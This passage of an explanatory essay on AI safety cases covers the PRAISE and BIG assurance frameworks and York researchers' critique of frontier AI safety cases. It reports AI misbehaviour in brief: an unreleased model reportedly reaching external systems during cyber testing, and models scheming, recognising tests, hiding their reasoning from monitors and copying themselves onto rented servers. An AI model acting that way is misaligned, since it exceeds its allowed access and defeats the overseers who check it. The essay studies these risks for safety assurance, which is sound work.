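The justice argument combines the matrices so that a reviewer can read across each row. Its first step is to remove "problematic role combinations", an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No group may bear only risk, any group that bears risk for minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained. The taxi drivers are in such a combination, and Porter and colleagues suggest retraining or redeploying them. If the developers cannot remove a problematic combination, the working assumption is that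 deployment would be unacceptable.

The second step is to check that the service does not entrench existing inequality, for example by making residents on low incomes travel further to find affordable transport. Finally, a mixed team of specialists and affected people, or trusted representatives, discusses the remaining distribution. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should be present so that the most powerful parties do not dominate.

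A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. Developers must show how the AI works and why people made the decisions they did. Otherwise, readers would have little more than the developer's word for the entries in the matrices. Porter and colleagues do not treat transparency as good in itself, because a company can bury an important fact in too much information. They borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's standard that information should be sufficient, truthful, relevant and clear.

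### From a pedestrian to a vision model

Pedestrians gain little from the robo-taxis beyond some improvement in safety and air quality. Under PRAISE, if their benefit is minimal, the decision-makers must increase it or compensate pedestrians in some other way. Porter and colleagues take the pedestrian example only as far as the ethics level. The steps below that level use invented details and figures to illustrate how the claim could pass through the rest of BIG.

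Suppose the ethics case contains the claim that the remaining risk to pedestrians is low enough to be fair. At the system level, the company analyses what happens if a car fails to give way at a crossing. It limits the cars to 20 mph on busy streets and adds a sensor that detects obstacles without having to recognise what they are. These measures reduce the risk to pedestrians but also slow journeys down, so the company has to revise the passengers' entry in the benefits matrix.

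The purpose-specific module covers the learned pedestrian detector. Suppose the detector must find at least 93% of people, a figure like the one in the AMLAS guidance. Wheelchair users make up 2% of the people in the test data. The detector finds 70% of them and 94% of everyone else, so it finds about 93.5% overall and passes, although it is five times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as another pedestrian.

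That result should change the ethics argument. "Pedestrians" is now too broad a group, because wheelchair users bear more risk and may gain no more than others. The matrix needs a separate row for them, and the company might need better training data or a separate accuracy requirement before it can claim that the distribution is fair. This is probably the strongest reason to put ethics and engineering in one case, because engineers who had only the overall requirement could stop once they met it, and an ethics panel that saw only the overall figure would have no reason to object.

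Habli and colleagues note that developers are already working on vision-language models, which interpret images and text, for self-driving vehicles. Suppose the robo-taxi uses one for unusual scenes, such as a steward waving people across the road. The taxi company did not train this model and may not know how many wheelchair users appeared in its training images. It can test the model on many such scenes, but these models sometimes produce plausible but false descriptions. Because the evidence about the model is weak, the company might set a stricter rule at the system level, allowing the model to make the car more cautious but never to cancel a stop that the detector has ordered.

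### Could a system fail?

Luke Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that ethical principles for AI are "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". He calls them meaningless because a company can define words like "justice" to suit decisions it has already made, isolated because ethics has little place in engineers' training or the culture of technology companies, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. He also notes that Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop them.

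Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE explains its contested terms and provides a specific place to argue about trade-offs. They also say it leaves room for the detailed work Munn prefers, such as examining datasets, which AMLAS can support. BIG strengthens this second reply by tying the ethical claims to engineering evidence. Their reply to the "toothless" criticism is weaker because it depends on what regulators will do. Porter and colleagues expect companies to find ethics harder to ignore as it increasingly informs regulation, but PRAISE itself gives nobody the power to stop a deployment.

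An assessor with that power could use the justice argument to fail some systems, but it would help less in deciding whether to approve a doubtful case. The rule against groups that bear only risk and the demand for evidence of benefits are both fairly clear. An assessor could also reject a case that omits an affected group or has no affected people or representatives in the final discussion. But a developer can avoid the rule about groups that bear only risk by listing a very small benefit, and PRAISE sets no threshold for "minimal" benefit, adequate compensation or an "undue" constraint. If one group still objects at the end, somebody has to decide whether its objection is reasonable, and the pattern has no rule for that.

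The first real application ran into this problem. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied PRAISE to Dora, an automated telephone service from the company Ufonia. Dora calls hospital patients, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. AR-TAS partly funded the work. The six authors, three of them from Ufonia, held four workshops among themselves and published interim results. They planned to involve more of the affected groups later.

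They found no clear problematic role combinations, but only on the assumption that the constraints on patients and clinicians were not "undue". The third rule is supposed to test whether those constraints are undue, so the assumption largely decides its result. Individual clinicians generally could not refuse to use Dora, and could not easily intervene once it had begun calling. Fixing this would remove part of the benefit, since Dora can call a list of 80 patients at the same time.

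The matrices also do not establish how much benefit justifies a given risk. In one study, Dora missed about 6% of the patients whom an ophthalmologist would have flagged. In routine use, 445 of 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Someone still has to decide how many saved appointments are worth one missed complication. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that such benefits and risks have no common scale and leave the problem to future work.

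The exercise still helped Kaas and colleagues notice that the existing evaluation had considered risks to patients, hospitals and the developer more thoroughly than risks to clinicians. They proposed letting patients choose a human caller and giving them a number to ring with concerns. A safety analysis alone might have missed these sensible changes, although the result would be more convincing if people outside the team had reached the same conclusions.

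### Where responsibility went

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) announced BIG as a "world-first comprehensive safety argument", but none of its four modules is about responsibility. Porter and colleagues had left responsibility out of PRAISE because it required different methods, particularly from law, and they expected a separate module to connect to theirs eventually. BIG does not include that module, although greater accountability is one of its stated goals and Philippa Ryan, who led York's work on responsibility models, is one of its authors.

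The ethics argument still includes responsibility, as a possible source of harm to people. Participants in the Dora workshops worried that clinicians would be blamed for a system they had not chosen and could barely control. They recommended that hospitals and regulators make clear who is responsible for what. In the robo-taxi example, Porter and colleagues suggest that a failing car should stop safely before handing over control, partly so that its passengers do not become a "moral crumple zone".

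Unfair blame can therefore appear in the residual-risk matrix, and the justice argument can cover whether one group bears too much of it. The responsibility models in York's later white paper could provide evidence about this, and also about badly divided duties at the system level. This seems workable, and AR-TAS's concern about liability sinks fits more naturally here than in a safety argument. But this approach mainly protects people from too much responsibility. A developer could show that no clinician or passenger faces unfair blame without showing that anyone else will answer for an injury or compensate the victim. BIG would need a separate claim to cover that, and it doesn't have one.

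### No complete case yet

Habli and colleagues revised the BIG paper twice in March 2025, and the version of 31 March appears to be the latest. In 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *The BIG Argument* still listed that paper and a brochure, but no worked safety case. Dora was the only application on the Centre's page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*. York does not appear to have published a complete case that covers the ethics, system and model levels for one real product.

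In *What’s Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) use BIG as the basis for studying general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. They warn that the way developers build these models can be more complex than established, context-specific assurance methods were designed to handle. This is a problem for the module to which York contributes the least of its own work.

A complete case would show whether one team can maintain all these links, since a single new test result may require changes at several levels. It would not show that the case had made the system safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking even in established industries, which have adopted them largely because the approach seems sensible. They also cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which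 highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise. A case that covers all three levels requires much more documentation, so its developers would need to show that it changes decisions about the product.

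## 2024 to 2026: The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Most of the templates that BIG borrows for general-purpose models come from researchers who study frontier AI, the most capable of these models. These researchers took up safety cases in 2024 to work out how a developer could show that a model would not cause a catastrophe. York researchers have since argued that the results leave out much of what makes a safety case useful.

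### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out the framework on which much of the later work builds. It defines a safety case as an argument that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment. "Unlikely" means an estimated probability below a threshold, for example 0.1%, and a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer can argue that the systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop them, that they are trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge them safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the later arguments in this list as models became more powerful.

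An inability argument starts with a "red team" of testers, who list ways in which users or the model could cause a catastrophe. The testers then design simpler tasks that those plans would require, and engineers train the model specifically to do them. If the model still fails at them, it presumably can't carry out the plans either. The list is the weak point because the testers have to be about as inventive as everyone who will later use the model, including people who connect it to software the testers never saw.

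Inability arguments also stop holding as models become more capable. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A developer in that position can hardly argue that its models are incapable of a serious attack, so it has to rely on safeguards or on the models' good behaviour.

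In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that both companies and governments use safety cases to govern frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year. Its alignment team also uses them to plan research, breaking a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on in parallel (Pfau, 2025, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*).

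*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this approach to models trained to argue against each other in front of a judge. It makes four claims: the model has become good at the debate game, a good debater is mostly honest, the model will not become significantly less honest in use, and the setting tolerates some errors. It also lists open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling.

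### Upstream and downstream safety

York's first detailed reply, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2024), came in December 2024, three months before the BIG paper. It distinguishes two approaches to safety. Downstream safety, the traditional approach, assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layouts, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety concerns a model's general properties regardless of its use, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to build a bomb.

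One of their examples is a language model that a company adapts to plan voyages for crewless ships. Upstream tests might show that the model refuses to help bomb-makers, but the ship's owner also needs to know whether it will plot a course over a sandbank at low tide. Downstream analysis has the opposite weakness because it starts from an intended use, and people may use a general-purpose model in ways that no analyst considered.

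McDermid and colleagues therefore propose a modular case that joins the two sides. BIG later joined the two sides as well, on the view that a model does harm only through a wider system. McDermid and colleagues also doubt arguments from inability and from deference to AI advisers, the first and last items on Clymer's list.

They suggest borrowing the idea of a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. If the same wording fools both filters, the figure may be as high as one in 100. Engineers have long checked backup systems for this problem, and AI developers who combine several safeguards need to do the same.

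### The critique of 2026

York's sharpest criticism is in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026). The paper was funded by SAINTS, a York centre that trains doctoral students in safe AI, rather than by AR-TAS, though Habli and Morgan were also AR-TAS investigators. Supporters of safety cases for frontier AI usually justify them by pointing to aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this only works if supporters also adopt those industries' techniques, and that otherwise they should call the exercise something else.

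Feakins and colleagues mainly object that the frontier work concentrates on the moment of deployment. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, but add that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines. Engineers fire birds into engines before release, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. They also object to the AI Security Institute's suggestion that arguments about organisational culture suit only less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think more capable systems need safer organisations. The Tempe crash supports this view, because Uber staff had felt discouraged from raising concerns.

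The OpenAI incident strengthens their argument, since the model reached external systems before any release. The comparison with engines is weaker, because aerospace engineers can usually predict what a thicker blade will do, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful development shows that people tried to make the model safe, but a safety case for it still has to rely more on tests than one for an engine does.

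Feakins and colleagues also find claims that rest on evidence with no argument connecting the two. They cite a published template for cyber risk, in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The fault in the template is that this claim is far too broad for the evidence. A system's failure in a hacking test doesn't show that it poses "no risk", and an argument should explain how the developer reaches that conclusion. Attaching evidence directly to a claim is itself normal in GSN, as the inspection report for the factory press shows, and Feakins and colleagues do it in an example of their own.

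Their third criticism concerns hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could cause harm. A model that learns a slightly wrong goal might flatter users in one setting and do serious damage in another. Feakins and colleagues ask whether such a flaw counts as a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their subject to catastrophes, but a team that records only catastrophic outcomes may miss its best warnings, because the same fault could cause many small failures first.

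### An example with the figures left blank

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a GSN argument. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The argument then addresses each hazardous event on a list, and they work through two of them. The first is output that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones.

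For each event, the developers argue that they have sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. These are some of the controls and the evidence that would support them:

| Hazardous event | Claim | Evidence, with figures left blank |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN output | Filtering the training data limits what the model can produce | X% fewer harmful outputs than from earlier models |
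| CBRN output | Written rules for the model help it to resist misuse | Testers needed more than X hours to get past them |
| CBRN output | Identity checks keep out malicious users | Only identified organisations or researchers can adapt the model |
| Deceptive alignment | Training methods such as debate make the model's stated reasoning more faithful | An X% increase in faithfulness |
| Deceptive alignment | Study of the model's internals improves understanding of its situational awareness | Signs that it recognised a test in under X% of examples |
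| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning | X% accuracy compared with human checks |

The CBRN half shows what York's approach adds, because a reviewer can follow each step the developers take and ask why they stopped where they did. Developers cannot remove all the dangerous information from an enormous training set, so they record what remains and train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. People can still get round this training, so the developers add "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner must accept that or do more to reduce it.

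The deceptive alignment half is much less convincing. Finding few examples of a model recognising a test could mean that it rarely did so or that the researchers' tools missed the signs. The diagram includes debate as a source of evidence, but the debate sketch depends on unsolved problems. Several of the other controls could also fail together, because a model that can disguise its reasoning might fool both the team that trains it and the team that monitors it. McDermid and colleagues' point about common-mode failure applies here, but the diagram includes no claim that the controls are independent.

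Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, as an implicit argument of this type. Deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Those percentages describe behaviour in tests, so a further argument is needed to get from them to the probability of a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues criticise this kind of missing step elsewhere.

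Their top goal also covers only catastrophic impact, which leaves out the smaller harms they had accused others of neglecting. They describe the example as a basis for later work. It is more useful as a list of what a developer would have to show than as evidence that anyone could show it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case needs a criterion for when a developer has reduced risk enough. British safety law often relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For example, a railway might have to install a cheap warning light that would prevent a few injuries, but not rebuild every station to prevent a single injury.

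Feakins and colleagues note that this principle is hard to apply to frontier AI. Engineers commonly measure risk by combining a harm's probability with its severity, and if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They say that ALARP eases the problem, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth more than any finite cost, so no measure is grossly disproportionate and the developer can never stop adding measures and deploy. The calculation also gives the same infinite expected loss for a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe as for a one-in-a-billion chance.

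If the severity is finite, the calculation is possible but not very useful. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and a regulator values preventing each death at £2 million. Reducing the probability by one in a million would then be worth £16 billion, even before the regulator gives extra weight to safety, as ALARP requires. No existing test can detect such a small change, so the developer could not show whether a measure had achieved it.

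Besides ALARP, the 2001 guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, describes a region of unacceptable risk, where an activity should not normally go ahead whatever its benefits. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the guidance proposes a limit of one chance in 5,000 per year. Clymer's example of 0.1%, or one chance in 1,000, is for catastrophes that could kill thousands. If the deployment lasted a year, that would be five times the limit the regulator proposed for a much smaller disaster.

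Feakins and colleagues cite this guidance when they explain ALARP but don't use its upper limit, which seems the more promising idea for frontier AI. A regulator can forbid a risk above a certain probability without putting a price on human extinction. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend setting lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes. Both approaches require someone to estimate the probability, and nobody has a reliable method for doing that with deceptive alignment.

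### Writing a case for a conclusion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. One of his reasons, according to Feakins and colleagues, is that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's thinking. This may be because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to collect reassuring results and explain away the others. A team that reports on risk can conclude that the risk is high and still have done its job.

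Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to the frontier version of the method. But the best-known example of the problem comes from established safety engineering. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had failed to deal with the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Feakins and colleagues themselves cite his review when they warn against "paper safety".

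Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change how the people writing them thought. Clymer and colleagues use the same term for a separate document that sets out the case against a system, so that reviewers can put it "on trial". Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The objection shows that Clymer and colleagues misread the precedent, but it is a poor reason to reject the trial, which would give somebody the job of finding what the developer missed.

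Both sides also rely too heavily on the record of older industries. As the BIG paper concedes, robust evidence that safety cases work is lacking even in those industries. Airlines and nuclear operators adopted many safety measures over the same decades, so it is difficult to tell how much any one of them contributed. Feakins and colleagues are right that frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" without many of the techniques, but nobody has yet shown that adopting the techniques would prevent accidents.

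### Where does the system end?

Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He argues that it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI at all, and that engineers who try immediately run into unsolved scientific questions. He says these are the questions researchers already study in "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

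Long first describes how assurance normally works. Engineers draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing whatever the designer controls. Nobody deals with some of the risks if the boundary is too small, and the designer is responsible for things they can't control if it is too large. Engineers then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and they usually consider harm from its intended use rather than from deliberate attacks. They also have to define harm, and definitions vary.

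Each step is manageable for a delivery robot. It is harder to draw a boundary around an AI agent that can write software, rent computers and start copies of itself. A copy on a rented server may be outside the designer's control, but leaving it outside the boundary would exclude one of the most worrying risks. Operating conditions are equally difficult to define. Under SACE, designers should describe them in enough detail to mention translucent walls, while the description suggested in the GSN example from Feakins and colleagues is "deployed publicly via an API", meaning that anyone's software can call the model. That covers almost anything people do with computers. The distinction between intended use and attack is also less clear if the model itself might be the attacker.

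This objection is weaker when a company uses a model for a narrow task. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise notes can say where the system ends, who uses it and what a dangerous mistake would be. York's downstream methods suit such cases well. For a general agent with wide access to the internet, Long's doubts seem justified, and a better diagram will not resolve them. Engineers can still make progress by restricting what the agent may do until they can define the system's boundary, although this gives up some of the generality that makes the agent valuable.

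### What developers have adopted

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for frontier AI by December 2025. These policies typically set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and require tests to see whether a model is approaching them. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2024 policy and Google DeepMind's 2025 policy both include safety cases. They compare the companies' capability levels with the integrity levels that engineers assign to safety equipment. Integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, whereas AI companies set their own capability levels.

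In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It then went further towards York's position. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The proposal brings safety cases into development, but Feakins and colleagues want them to cover a model's whole life.

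Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines would work. The documentation covers training, the secure environment that contains the model, and live monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case prepares a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice.

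The dissenting report is a sensible answer to the worry about one-sided arguments, and it is much like the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed. But the report's author works for the company. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the case, but only the company's leaders have vetoes.

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a stricter scheme in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). Under it, a company would have to halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. He objects that dangerous deployments are only part of the problem, since a thief could steal a model or the methods for making it. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous.

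If that is true, strict auditors would reject every such case and the scheme would stop development. Westover expects the opposite, because auditors would have no settled principles to apply and would face heavy pressure to let work continue. His objection is therefore largely about whether auditors are independent and who bears the burden of proof, and no argument pattern can resolve those questions. He would rather begin with direct limits, such as restricting the computing power companies use for AI research, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

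Anthropic's chief executive also asks for rules that do not depend entirely on a developer's argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, as well as embedded outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A duty to assess risk is weaker than a duty to write a safety case, because a company can list its risks without arguing that they are acceptable.

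Bu reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that safety counts in performance reviews. This assigns role responsibility, which AR-TAS set out to study, but the team's white paper on evidencing responsibility excludes frontier models. Someone applying York's approach would probably ask whether the same leader also has to deliver the model on time, and what happens when the two duties conflict.
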